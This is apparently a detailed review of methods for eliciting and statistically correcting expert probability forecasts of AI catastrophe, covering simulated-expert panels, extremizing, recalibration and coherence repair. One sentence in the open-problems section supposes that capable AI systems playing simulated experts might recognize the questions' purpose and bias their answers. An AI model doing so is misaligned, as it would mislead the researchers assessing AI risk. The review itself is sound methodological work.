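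An equal split across the five levels would give each 20%. If the pull toward equal shares had a strength of 0.2, correcting for it would reduce a mean of 5% to 1.25% but leave 21.5% almost unchanged, at 21.9%. The finding that every risk exceeds 5% is therefore much more sensitive to this correction than the estimates for the most serious risks are. The strength of the pull can't be estimated from the experts' answers because they all used the same five levels. Merging the two mildest levels for a random half of the panel would have helped to measure it.

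Pilot testing did prevent one error. The financial threshold for catastrophe was originally $10 billion, but the pilot showed that some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year, so Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion. However, the level below stops at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

The 24 probabilities also cannot be added up to get the probability of at least one catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask for. The categories overlap, so an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

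In the later rounds, experts saw the distribution of answers and other people's reasons, with their own earlier answers already filled in. This saved time but made keeping the old answer the easiest choice. Prava and colleagues described anchoring on earlier answers, so stable answers across rounds are weak evidence that the experts reconsidered their views.

### Simulated experts

Because suitable experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists. For the ransomware risk model, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the risk model combined all the factors, the increase in risk based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the language model's.

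Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. The panels estimated how often an AI agent succeeds at hacking tasks, given the success rates of other agents. For the two leading models they tested, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates on three benchmarks, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. The panels' ranges were less reliable and contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

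Agreement with human experts is a weaker test because human panels disagree with each other. In an earlier study, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that criminals with AI help could develop a piece of malware, and their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. A simulated panel was within 5 points of one human panel, which is reassuring only if that panel was the more accurate of the two.

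Discussion brought simulated experts on the same model close to agreement without removing the error they shared. Lorenz and Fritz found that in the first round, different personas on the same model gave answers 2.4 points apart on average, and the same persona on different models 4.8 points apart. Feedback reduced the first gap to 0.5 points but the second only to 4.4. A panel built on one model would therefore look almost unanimous while keeping that model's bias.

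Simulated panels are more useful for finding faults in a question. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, the simulated experts gave strangely low figures for ransom payments. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that their payments average $550,000. The question was only about victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the average across all victims. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, one panel's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

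### Problems that remain unsolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. One problem is whom to ask, since few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Superforecasters might fill some of the gap, but nobody knows whether they can judge how much an AI capability would help with one step of a cyberattack. Experts simulated by AI are cheap, but using AI to estimate AI risks is circular, and more capable systems might recognize the purpose of the questions and bias their answers.

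Another problem is that most models treat their quantities as independent, although a model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related. If two steps of an attack each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 4% if they are independent, but could be as high as 20% if a single AI capability would make both succeed. Murray and colleagues partly avoid this error by asking for the probability of each step given success at the previous one, which is a harder question to answer.

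The workshop found no agreed way to validate a model of events that have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual parts of the model, for instance by giving some novice hackers access to AI and comparing their success with the experts' estimates. Their research priorities include such experiments, standards for judging a model's quality without outcomes, and comparisons of different language models as simulated experts. Such an experiment would show whether experts misjudge one step, but it would not check the probability of the whole catastrophe.

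### Distortions to prevent in the question

An analyst can undo a distortion only if different beliefs still lead to different answers. If the lowest option on a scale is 1%, people who believe 1%, 0.1% and 0.001% may all choose it, and no formula can then tell them apart. The same problem arises when respondents interpret a question differently and don't explain how. Coarse scales and ambiguous wording are worth fixing before the survey, along with missing causes and pressure to agree with the group.

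Subadditivity and the pull toward equal shares also call for changing the question, but for a different reason. A formula could reverse both effects if the analyst knew how strong they were, but in Ding and Feldman's replication the pull varied widely between questions. The analyst therefore has to measure the pull by asking different versions of the catastrophe question itself.

Elicitation can partly correct overconfidence in ranges. The four-step question reduces it, and seed questions can show how much is left. Better wording is less likely to remove the shared pull toward 50% that comes from noise or caution, and it cannot recover information that averaging discards. Both problems need a correction after the experts have answered, and the size of that correction has to be based on something other than their answers to the catastrophe question.

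## Forecasting tournaments: recalibration tested against known outcomes

Forecasting tournaments have known outcomes, which forecasts of AI catastrophe lack. From 2011, IARPA, the research branch of the American intelligence agencies, sponsored tournaments in which research teams recruited thousands of people to forecast political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Recalibration made the teams' pooled forecasts more accurate. But part of the improvement came from restoring information lost in averaging rather than from correcting anyone's judgement, and the tournaments provide little evidence about probabilities as low as those many experts give to an AI catastrophe.

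### The correction curve

The usual curve is the linear-in-log-odds function, used here to undo a distortion instead of describing one. It turns a stated probability p into a corrected probability c:

c = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The log-odds of c are γ times the log-odds of p, plus ln δ. A slope γ above 1 extremizes, meaning it moves probabilities away from 50%, and a slope below 1 moves them toward 50%. The constant δ then multiplies the odds, so a δ of 0.5 halves them.

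Suppose a panel's pooled forecast was 30% on 100 questions and 70% on another 100, and the events happened in 10 of the first group and 70 of the second. The two forecasts are 1.69 apart in log-odds, but the observed frequencies, 10% and 70%, are 3.04 apart. The slope of the recalibration curve is therefore 3.04/1.69, or 1.80. With a δ of 0.51, the curve turns 30% into 10% and leaves 70% unchanged.

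Real forecasts take many values, and no curve of this kind fits them all exactly. The analyst therefore searches for the γ and δ that give the lowest total logarithmic or Brier score.

Karmarkar's 1978 version sets δ to 1 and leaves only the slope to fit. It keeps 50% unchanged and treats an event and its opposite alike. With a slope of 2, 20% becomes 5.9% and 80% becomes 94.1%. With any other δ, the analyst has to decide which outcome counts as the event. If an event and its opposite are both given a 50% probability, a curve with a δ of 0.51 changes both to 34%. For the two probabilities to sum to 100%, the curve for the opposite has to use 1/δ instead.

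### Correcting before or after averaging

In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014) compared several ways of combining the curve with averaging. Their data came from 1,401 volunteers who forecast 176 events on a website. Each question asked whether something would happen by a given date, such as whether Greece would default on its debt in July 2011.

A curve fitted to past questions partly fits chance in how those questions turned out, so a fair test needs questions left out of the fitting. Turner and colleagues split the questions into ten groups, fitted each method to nine of them and scored it on the tenth, then repeated this until they had tested on every group. They replaced answers of 0% and 100% with 0.1% and 99.9% to avoid infinite log-odds. The plain mean of the volunteers' probabilities had a Brier score of about 0.153.

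| Method | Brier score | Improvement over the plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average probabilities, then correct | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Correct, then average probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Correct, then average log-odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Correct with individual curves, then average probabilities | 0.141 | 8.0% |
| Correct with individual curves, then average log-odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

Averaging log-odds did best. When every forecaster gets the same correction curve, the order of averaging and correcting matters only if probabilities are averaged. In that case, averaging first did slightly better. The 95% interval for its improvement ran from 8.8% to 35.4%, so its small lead over correcting first may be due to chance.

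One plausible reason to average probabilities before correcting them is that correcting each answer first makes a mistaken one more extreme. Suppose three people say 80%, 80% and 30% about an event that is likely. Applying a slope of 2 to each answer lowers the 30% to 16%, and the corrected answers average 68%. Averaging first gives 63%, which the same slope raises to 75%.

Turner and colleagues judged that fitting a separate curve for each volunteer improved the forecasts too little to justify the extra complexity. The individual-curve version that averaged log-odds had the best overall score, but a single common curve was more accurate on 131 of the 176 questions. Some volunteers had answered only one question, so their curves relied almost entirely on other people's results.

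The 26.7% improvement overstates the effect of the curve itself, because the comparison is with a mean of probabilities and some of the gain may come from switching to log-odds.

The winning curve had a slope of about 1.16 and a δ of about 0.50. It turns 10% into 3.8%, 50% into 33% and 90% into 86%, so most of the correction is a downward shift. Most of the events in the data did not happen. The same curve would make forecasts less accurate on questions where the event usually happens, unless forecasters overestimated those events too.

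### Two reasons to extremize a pooled forecast

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, began by noting that random noise pulls the mean of people's answers toward 50%. The median should not be affected, because errors in each direction are equally common. Baron and colleagues were therefore puzzled that extremizing also improved the median.

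Their explanation is that forecasters know they are missing information. Someone who has read two articles pointing to a change of government may think it very likely, but still say 70% because other articles might point the other way. That caution is sensible for one person, but if many people reach 70% after reading different articles, someone who had read all the articles could be much more confident.

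In the model, each forecaster is cautious and multiplies the log-odds suggested by their evidence by a fraction. Extremizing by the inverse of that fraction undoes the caution, so a slope of 2 would mean that people had halved their log-odds. Noise does not affect the median, so the best slope for the median measures caution alone. The mean needs a higher slope, and the difference shows the effect of noise.

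Baron and colleagues fitted Karmarkar's curve to 80 questions from the first year of their tournament. For each question, they divided forecasters into two groups by self-rated expertise on its subject.

| Group and pooling rule | Best slope | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
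| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The more expert group needed less extremizing under both rules. Baron and colleagues think these forecasters had more of the available information and so moderated their probabilities less. But overconfidence would also reduce the extremizing needed, so the result does not prove that the experts were better informed. Their pooled forecasts were more accurate than the less expert group's before correction, but less accurate after it. These experts were only the tournament participants who were more confident on each question, so they are a poor stand-in for AI researchers.

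The slopes are less certain than they look. When Baron and colleagues left out one question at a time, the slopes had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.09. The jackknife, the usual formula for converting such figures to standard errors, multiplies them by about nine, giving roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Both groups answered the same questions, so the difference between their slopes may be more reliable than either slope. The scores after correction also somewhat overstate accuracy, because they come from the same questions used to choose the slopes.

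### Which part of the slope corrects an error

A slope above 1 can be appropriate even when every expert is well calibrated. If two calibrated experts start at even odds and each reaches 80% on independent evidence, the correct pooled forecast is 94%, which a slope of 2 produces. Applying that slope to either expert's forecast alone would make it overconfident.

The right slope depends on how much evidence the experts share. Suppose two experts start at even odds. Both see one piece of evidence that doubles the odds, and each also sees a private piece that doubles them again. Both say 80%, but the three pieces together give odds of eight to one, or 89%, which requires a slope of 1.5. If the experts share all their evidence, 80% is the right pooled answer and the slope should be 1. AI researchers who have read the same arguments about catastrophe may be close to this last case, even if there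 are thousands of them.

The gap between the slopes for the mean and the median also measures more than misjudgement. In Baron and colleagues' model, noise includes both careless answers and honest differences between people who have seen different evidence. The median's slope can't show whether forecasters were appropriately cautious or too cautious.

Baron and colleagues suggest asking forecasters how likely they would be to forecast correctly if they had all the available information. A survey on AI risk could ask this without waiting for an outcome. The answers would be noisy, since people would have to guess at what they don't know. For a catastrophe decades away, many might reply that the missing information does not exist yet, and extremizing cannot make up for information that nobody has.

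### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are not calibrated

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated whenever at least two different forecasts get some weight. The average lies too close to the base rate, the share of such events that happen. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extended the result to forecasts of quantities such as economic growth.

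Their explanation is that forecasts vary more when the forecaster knows more. In a region where it rains on 20% of days, someone who knows nothing else about the weather says 20% every day, while a well-informed forecaster says nearly 0% on some days and nearly 100% on others. Averaging several people's forecasts reduces this variation, so the average resembles the forecasts of someone who knows less than the best-informed member of the group. Satopää and Ungar note that the median and similar rules have the same weakness.

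In a separate paper, Satopää and colleagues (2014) conclude from the success of extremizing that forecasters disagree at least partly because they have different information. An extremized forecast can lie outside the range of the individual forecasts, as when two people say 80% and the pooled answer is 94%. Differences in information can explain why the best pooled forecast leaves that range so often, which there would be little reason to expect if people differed only because of random errors around the right answer.

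The theorem also implies that extremizing should move the average forecast away from the base rate rather than away from 50%. If the average forecast of rain is 30% and the base rate is 20%, Satopää and Ungar show that the forecast should go up, because the forecasters' evidence suggests that rain is more likely than usual. Moving it away from 50% would lower it instead. The log-odds curve can extremize away from the base rate with a suitable δ. For a slope of 2 and a base rate of 20%, a δ of 4 leaves 20% unchanged and raises 30% to 42%.

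This helps separate error from lost information in Turner and colleagues' results. The curve they fitted to the plain averages lowered those below about 68% and raised those above it. If the volunteers had been calibrated, the dividing line should have been near the base rate, which was below 50%. Noise alone would have put it near 50%. The higher line suggests that the volunteers overestimated the chance of change, at least for these events.

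### How much the fitted slope adds

Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, provide a clearer test of how much the fitted correction contributes. They pooled the forecasts of 2,365 people on 166 political and economic questions over about 20 months. Their model tracks a hidden pooled log-odds for each question from day to day. In the model, people at each of five levels of self-rated expertise report those log-odds multiplied by a factor specific to their level. The researchers estimated these factors from questions with known outcomes. A factor below 1 means the group is underconfident, and the correction divides the group's reported log-odds by that factor.

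On held-out questions, with every question weighted equally, a moving average of probabilities had a Brier score of 0.102. The log-odds model scored 0.089 without a fitted correction and 0.082 with it. So about two thirds of the improvement came from working in log-odds and tracking each question over time, and the rest came from correcting underconfidence.

Two simpler methods also used past outcomes. One extremized the average log-odds, and the other adjusted the average probability using Ranjan and Gneiting's curve, which is based on the beta distribution. They scored 0.090 and 0.091, so the exact shape of the curve made little difference.

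A more flexible version of the model was the most accurate on questions open for 30 days or less, even though its forecasts were overconfident overall. Most of these questions involved little uncertainty, and on easy questions an overconfident forecast usually favors the correct outcome. An analyst who chose a slope based on such questions would extremize too much on harder ones.

Before testing, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues relabelled the questions so that exactly half of the events counted as having happened. A forecast of 10% that Greece would default could become a forecast of 90% that it would not. This set the base rate at 50%, which makes 50% the natural point to extremize away from, but forecasts of AI catastrophe are not balanced in this way.

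Another reason for caution, raised in the forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, is that extremizing adds a number, the slope, for the analyst to choose. With no outcomes to test it against, an analyst could pick whichever value produces the risk estimate they already favour.

### When a slope below 1 is better

Baron and colleagues report later cases in which the best slope was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when it is appropriate to move a forecast toward the middle, which it calls anti-extremizing.

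Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, studied professional economists whom the European Central Bank asks each quarter to divide 100% among ranges of inflation, economic growth and unemployment. They adapted Karmarkar's curve to C categories by moving probabilities away from 1/C instead of away from 50%, so the correction depends on how many categories the question lists. With a slope of 2, a 10% probability falls to 4.7% if there are five categories but rises to 19% if there are 20. That makes sense if respondents tend toward equal shares, but not if they ignore the number of categories.

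For each forecast made between 2001 and 2017, Han and Budescu calculated the slope that would have given the best score. The median was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for unemployment. Many forecasts would therefore have scored better if they had been less extreme.

These slopes are weak evidence about calibration, because Han and Budescu chose each one after the outcome was known. For a calibrated forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance, the best non-negative slope is infinite if the event happens and zero if it doesn't, though 70% could have been correct in either case.

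In a more practical test, Han and Budescu used slopes from earlier forecasts to correct later ones. For the current year, this reduced the average Brier score from 0.090 to 0.061 for inflation, from 0.186 to 0.127 for growth, and from 0.071 to 0.048 for unemployment. Of the forecasts that changed, 79% improved.

The same method made forecasts less accurate both two years ahead and five or six years ahead. At two years, it worsened the average score for all three, raising it from 0.275 to 0.365 for inflation and from 0.320 to 0.472 for growth. By the time a long-range forecast can be scored, its slope is years out of date, and the economy may have changed. Forecasts about 2100 are an extreme case, since their own slope would not be available until 2100.

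### Bias, noise and information

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues attribute forecast error to bias, noise and lack of information. Bias makes forecasts too high or too low on the whole. Noise makes them vary in ways unrelated to the outcomes, for instance when someone reacts to irrelevant news. A forecaster who always states the base rate has neither bias nor noise, but lacks information about which events will happen.

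In the statistical model, an event happens if the sum of all the relevant signals is positive. Each forecaster adds up some of those signals along with some irrelevant ones. Bias is the difference between the forecaster's average total and the average true total. Information is the covariance between the two totals, and noise is the variance of the forecaster's total minus that covariance. The model estimates all three from many forecasts with known outcomes, so it cannot estimate them from a single survey about extinction.

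The researchers applied the model to four years of tournament forecasts. For forecasts that untrained forecasters made thirty days before the outcome, averaging the probabilities reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. Averaging also increased bias and lost information, which worsened the score by about 0.02. Averaging on a scale much like log-odds largely avoided the 0.02 worsening.

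They then examined a method that recalibrates the average and gives more weight to recent forecasts and to more accurate, more active forecasters. Recalibration produced nearly all of the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information, while the weighting reduced noise. The recalibration curve shifts and stretches the pooled forecast, which weighting alone can do only to a limited extent.

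The benefits depended on how far away the outcome was. Close to the outcome, some forecasters got news before others, and methods that combined this scattered information gained the most. Further from the outcome, forecasters were more equally uninformed, and reducing bias mattered more. Recalibration also added some noise to these earlier forecasts, probably because the recalibration curve had fitted chance patterns in past questions.

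The longest horizon in this analysis was about 60 days. If the trend continues over decades, forecasters of AI catastrophe have little separate information to combine, so the part of a tournament slope that makes up for lost information should mostly disappear. The part that corrects bias would remain, but it may be quite different for AI.

Plain averaging of superforecasters' forecasts did as well as methods fitted to past outcomes, except shortly before a question resolved. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues infer that most of the disagreement among superforecasters is noise. These results give little support for extremizing a superforecaster panel's average on questions about the distant future, although nobody has tested this on questions about extinction.

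### Transfer to rare events

A slope of 2 turns a pooled forecast of 3% into about 0.1%. The table applies three of the fitted curves to small probabilities. Each curve belongs to a different pooling rule, so each figure shows what an analyst would report if that rule gave the number at the top.

| Curve | 20% | 3% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, average log-odds (slope 1.16, δ 0.50) | 9.1% | 0.88% | 0.24% |
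| Baron and colleagues, experts' median (slope 1.78) | 7.8% | 0.21% | 0.03% |
| Baron and colleagues, experts' mean (slope 2.43) | 3.3% | 0.02% | 0.001% |

For a stated probability of 20%, the highest of the three corrected values is less than three times the lowest, but for 3% it is about 40 times the lowest. All three curves improved forecasts of political events, so tournament results give an analyst little help in choosing one for a rare catastrophe.

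Part of the problem is that many of these studies chose or tested their curves with the Brier score, which penalizes large relative errors near zero very little. If a curve lowers a correct probability of 30% to 15%, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.0225 per question. If it lowers a correct probability of 3% to 0.1%, the expected score worsens by only 0.0008, although the forecast is now 30 times too low. Forecasts in the middle of the scale can therefore determine a curve's slope almost entirely, even if the curve is badly wrong near zero. The logarithmic score penalizes the two errors about equally, by 0.072 and 0.073.

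There are also few data on forecasts near zero. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues collected forecasts in whole percentage points and changed 0% to 1%, so their test included no individual forecast below 1%. Even for forecasts of 3%, a few questions provide little evidence. If a panel gives 3% to each of 20 independent events, there is a 54% chance that none will happen if the panel is right, and a 98% chance if the true probability of each is 0.1%. Seeing none happen would therefore less than double the odds in favour of 0.1%. If none of 100 such events happened, those odds would be multiplied by 19, so a tournament designed around unlikely events could test the correction properly, at least for events of the kind it included.

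Even then, extinction might need a correction in the opposite direction. If experts who give low probabilities are overconfident, the slope should be below 1, and a slope of 0.5 would raise 3% to 15%. The base rate could also reverse the correction. Suppose two calibrated experts start from a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each has independent evidence that multiplies the odds by five. Both say 4.8%, but their combined evidence supports 20%. Extremizing away from 50% with a slope of 2 would lower the forecast to 0.25%, which would be right if both had started from 50% and had independent evidence against a catastrophe. An analyst who sees only the two forecasts cannot tell these cases apart, so a survey whose forecasts might be extremized should also ask experts what probability they started from.

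## Corrections that need no known outcomes

Recalibration estimates its slope from resolved questions, and no question about an AI catastrophe has resolved. Other corrections use respondents' answers instead. Coherence repair adjusts inconsistent probabilities until they satisfy the rules of probability. A newer method uses people's predictions of each other's forecasts to estimate the probability they all started from. Both have improved accuracy in experiments, but neither guarantees a better answer to a single question, such as how likely extinction is.

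### The nearest consistent answers

Suppose someone gives 30% to an event and 80% to its complement, the event not happening. Coherence repair looks for the pair of probabilities that sums to 100% and is closest to these answers. The usual measure of distance is the sum of the squared changes. If the repaired probability of the event is x, that of the complement must be 1 − x, so the analyst minimizes:

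(x − 0.3)² + (1 − x − 0.8)²

The derivative is 2(x − 0.3) + 2(x − 0.2), which is zero when x is 0.25, so the repaired answers are 25% and 75%. The original answers added up to 110%, and each falls by 5 points, half of the excess.

The same approach works for an event with two mutually exclusive parts. If a person gives the parts a and b and the whole w, the analyst looks for the x and y that minimize:

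(x − a)² + (y − b)² + (x + y − w)²

Setting both derivatives to zero shows that each part must fall by as much as the whole rises, so each of the three answers moves by a third of the excess, (a + b − w)/3. Suppose someone gives 8% and 7% to two kinds of AI catastrophe but only 10% to AI catastrophe as a whole. The excess is 5 percentage points, and the corrected answers are 6.3%, 5.3% and 11.7%. If other kinds of catastrophe are also possible, the two parts can sum to less than the whole, and the answers need correcting only when the parts sum to more.

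With n parts, each answer moves by the excess divided by n + 1, so the whole moves less as the list gets longer. Suppose a respondent gives 1.5% to each of ten routes to catastrophe and 4% to catastrophe overall. The excess is 11 points and each answer moves by one, so the whole rises only to 5% while the routes' total falls from 15% to 5%. The corrected total is close to the respondent's original 4% only because the survey asked about so many parts.

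### What the guarantee covers

Replacing an expert's answers with the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance, cannot worsen the total Brier score, whatever happens. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, describe the coherent sets of answers as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Each possible outcome, written as ones and zeros, is a point in this solid. Moving from a point outside the solid to the nearest point on it shortens the distance to every point in the solid, including the eventual outcome. The total Brier score is the square of the distance to that outcome, so it falls too.

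In the example of 30% and 80%, the total score falls from 1.13 to 1.125 if the event happens and from 0.13 to 0.125 if it doesn't. But if the event happens, lowering its probability to 25% worsens the score for that probability from 0.49 to 0.56. The total improves only because the complement's score improves by more, from 0.64 to 0.56. In that case, an official who needs only the probability of the event would have been better off with the original 30%.

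Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a more general result. For every incoherent set of answers, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome, but no set of answers has a lower total penalty than a coherent set in every possible outcome. This holds for any continuous scoring rule under which people minimize their expected penalty by stating what they believe, provided the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each event. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

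The theorem doesn't identify a single best replacement. In an example from Predd and colleagues, someone gives 95% to an event and 55% to a broader event that includes it. Changing these answers to 60% and 90% would lower the total Brier score whatever happened, and so would changing them to 75% and 75%, the nearest coherent answers. The guarantee of a lower score is no reason to choose 60% over 75% for the narrower event, or 75% over 60%.

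### Repairs near zero

Least squares gives a one-point change the same weight at 1% as at 50%. Suppose a respondent gives 1% to an AI catastrophe and 95% to no catastrophe. The answers fall four points short of 100%, so the correction adds two points to each. The probability of catastrophe triples to 3%, while the probability of no catastrophe rises only from 95% to 97%. The guaranteed improvement in the total Brier score is only 0.0008.

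The repair that matches the logarithmic score averages log-odds instead. The respondent's 95% for no catastrophe implies a 5% chance of one, and averaging the log-odds of 1% and 5% gives 2.3%. A third repair divides both original answers by their sum, which gives 1.04%. All three repairs produce coherent estimates, but the highest is nearly three times the lowest.

Replacing stated probabilities with the nearest valid set can reduce a real risk to 0%. The physicians studied by Redelmeier and colleagues gave the heart-attack patient an average probability of 14% for death in hospital and 26%, 55% and 69% for the three other possible outcomes. These total 164%, and subtracting an equal share of the 64-point excess from each would leave −2% for death in hospital. The nearest valid set gives that outcome 0% and the others 9%, 38% and 52%. Dividing each probability by the total instead gives death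 in hospital 8.5%, which is far more plausible.

### Repairing a whole panel

Osherson and Vardi extended repair from one person's answers to a panel's. Their coherent approximation principle pools everyone's answers and finds the nearest coherent probabilities for all the events. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out that plain averaging needs every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. Suppose one expert gives an AI catastrophe a 2% chance, and another, who answers only about biology, gives a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe caused by an engineered pandemic. Each expert is coherent, but together their answers make the narrower event more likely than the broader one. The nearest coherent probabilities are 3.5% for both events.

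If all the experts are coherent and answer every question, the method gives the plain mean. It then has the mean's weaknesses, including the loss of information that extremizing tries to recover.

Finding the nearest coherent set is computationally infeasible for large panels judging many related events. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues approximated that set by repeatedly repairing groups of at most three related answers. They tested the method on five panels with 160 members in total. Each person judged 10 simple events and 24 combinations, such as one event happening and another not. The table gives average Brier scores.

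| Panel | Original answers | Each person repaired | Plain average | Panel repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks (47 business students) | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators (31 students) | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball game 1 (29 fans) | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball game 2 (36 fans) | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Property and pollution (17 homeowners) | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

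The theorem guaranteed that repairing each person's answers would improve their scores, so the experiment only measured the size of the improvement, which was 9% to 19%. Repairing the whole panel's answers improved on the plain average by 3% to 14%. Even so, the stock panel scored only slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by saying 50% every time.

Another measure is the average probability people gave to events that happened minus the average they gave to events that did not. It provides stronger evidence, because the theorem does not guarantee that repair will improve it. Individual repair widened this gap in all five panels, for example from 6.4 to 10.9 points for stocks. This suggests that repair helped separate likely events from unlikely ones, which relabelling bins of forecasts cannot do. Repairing the whole panel narrowed the gap again in four of the five, but it was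 still at least as wide as in the original answers.

### Giving consistent forecasters more weight

If careful, knowledgeable people are also more consistent, an analyst can give more weight to consistent forecasters without knowing how any question turned out. Wang, Kulkarni and Poor tried this in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), using nearly half a million forecasts by about 16,000 people on events related to the 2008 American presidential election. They introduced two measures of a person's likely credibility, and weighting people by these measures made the pooled forecasts significantly more accurate than adjusting the forecasts for coherence with equal weights.

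A study of 50 British intelligence analysts found no such benefit. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, asked each analyst for the probabilities that a fictional person belonged to each of four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's size and how common each of 12 characteristics was in it, so the researchers could calculate reference answers with Bayes' theorem, assuming the characteristics were independent within each tribe.

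Half the analysts used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique from their agency's training. They rated how consistent each piece of evidence was with each hypothesis. Their four probabilities summed to 177% on average, versus 154% for the others. Across all 50 analysts, least-squares repair reduced the average error per answer from 23 to 15 percentage points. Averaging the repaired answers reduced it further, to 9 points.

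When Mandel and colleagues generated four probabilities at random, repair cut the average error from 33 to 21 points, about as much as it had for the analysts. So most of the analysts' improvement may have come from making four numbers sum to 100%, and little from their knowledge. Dividing each analyst's answers by their total did slightly better than least squares, with an average error of 13 points, but the study had only one set of correct answers for comparing the two repairs.

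The researchers weighted each analyst by the distance d between their original and repaired answers, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Someone who answered 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would have a d of 0.1, because each answer would fall by 5 percentage points. The weights match the formula e^(−5d), so that person would get 61% of the weight of a perfectly coherent analyst. Someone who answered 50% four times would get 8%.

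Before repair, the amount by which an analyst's total missed 100% accounted for 73% of the average error in the group that used the technique and 50% in the other group. Repair removes that part of the error. Weighting the repaired answers by coherence made the pooled answers slightly less accurate than weighting them equally, so coherence was apparently a poor guide to which analysts had less of the error that remained.

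Weighting had worked better in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013). According to Mandel and colleagues, repair improved answers to general-knowledge questions in that study, and weighting improved them substantially more. They suggest that coherence helped identify who knew the facts in that study, whereas the analysts all had the same information. It isn't clear which case questions about extinction resemble, because AI researchers differ in what they know, but perhaps not in what they know about how a catastrophe would happen.

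A survey could measure coherence with few extra questions. Olson and Karvetski (2013), in *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, asked for just two judgements besides the probability of interest. But weighting respondents by how far their answers are from the nearest coherent set would favour people who give low probabilities. Suppose one respondent gives two exclusive kinds of catastrophe 20% each and catastrophe as a whole 25%, while another gives 0.2%, 0.2% and 0.25%. Their answers are equally inconsistent in relative terms, but the paper's formula gives the first respondent a weight of 0.65 and the second 0.996. This would lower the pooled risk estimate even if both respondents were equally skilled. Measuring distance in log-odds would reduce the problem.

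### Forecasts of other people's forecasts

Extremizing away from 50% assumes that forecasters started there. If they all started from 70% and their average is now 60%, their evidence points against the event. The pooled forecast should therefore be below 60%, but a slope of 2.5 applied around 50% raises it to 73%.

In *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, Peker and Wilkening (2025) estimate the shared starting point from each person's probability and their prediction of the average probability that others will give. Someone with no private evidence should give the shared starting point for both. Someone with private evidence should move their own answer further from that point than their prediction for others, who may not have seen that evidence.

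The analyst fits a straight line that relates the predictions to people's own probabilities, then finds where the two are equal:

starting point = intercept / (1 − slope of the line)

For example, suppose people who say 40% predict an average of 55%, and people who say 80% predict 75%. The line has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 35%, so the estimated starting point is 70%. The correction then extremizes away from that point:

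corrected log-odds = starting log-odds + γ × (average log-odds − starting log-odds)

"Average log-odds" here means the log-odds of the mean probability. With a mean of 60%, a starting point of 70% and a γ of 2.5, the corrected probability is 44%.

Peker and Wilkening tested this on 908 true-or-false questions, each answered by 79 to 99 people. Most were about science, and the others were about the prices of artworks, American football, and whether a state's largest city is its capital, which people often wrongly assume. The average forecast was on the wrong side of 50% on 284 of the questions. Extremizing away from 50% moved the average toward the correct answer on 69% of the 908 questions, and extremizing away from the estimated starting point did so on 77%.

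With a γ of 2.5, the new method's Brier score was 0.056 lower on average than that of ordinary extremizing with the same slope. The median difference was only 0.002, because the method made a large difference on only some questions, mostly those whose average probability was near 50%. The gains came from the questions about science and state capitals. The two methods did about equally well on artworks and football.

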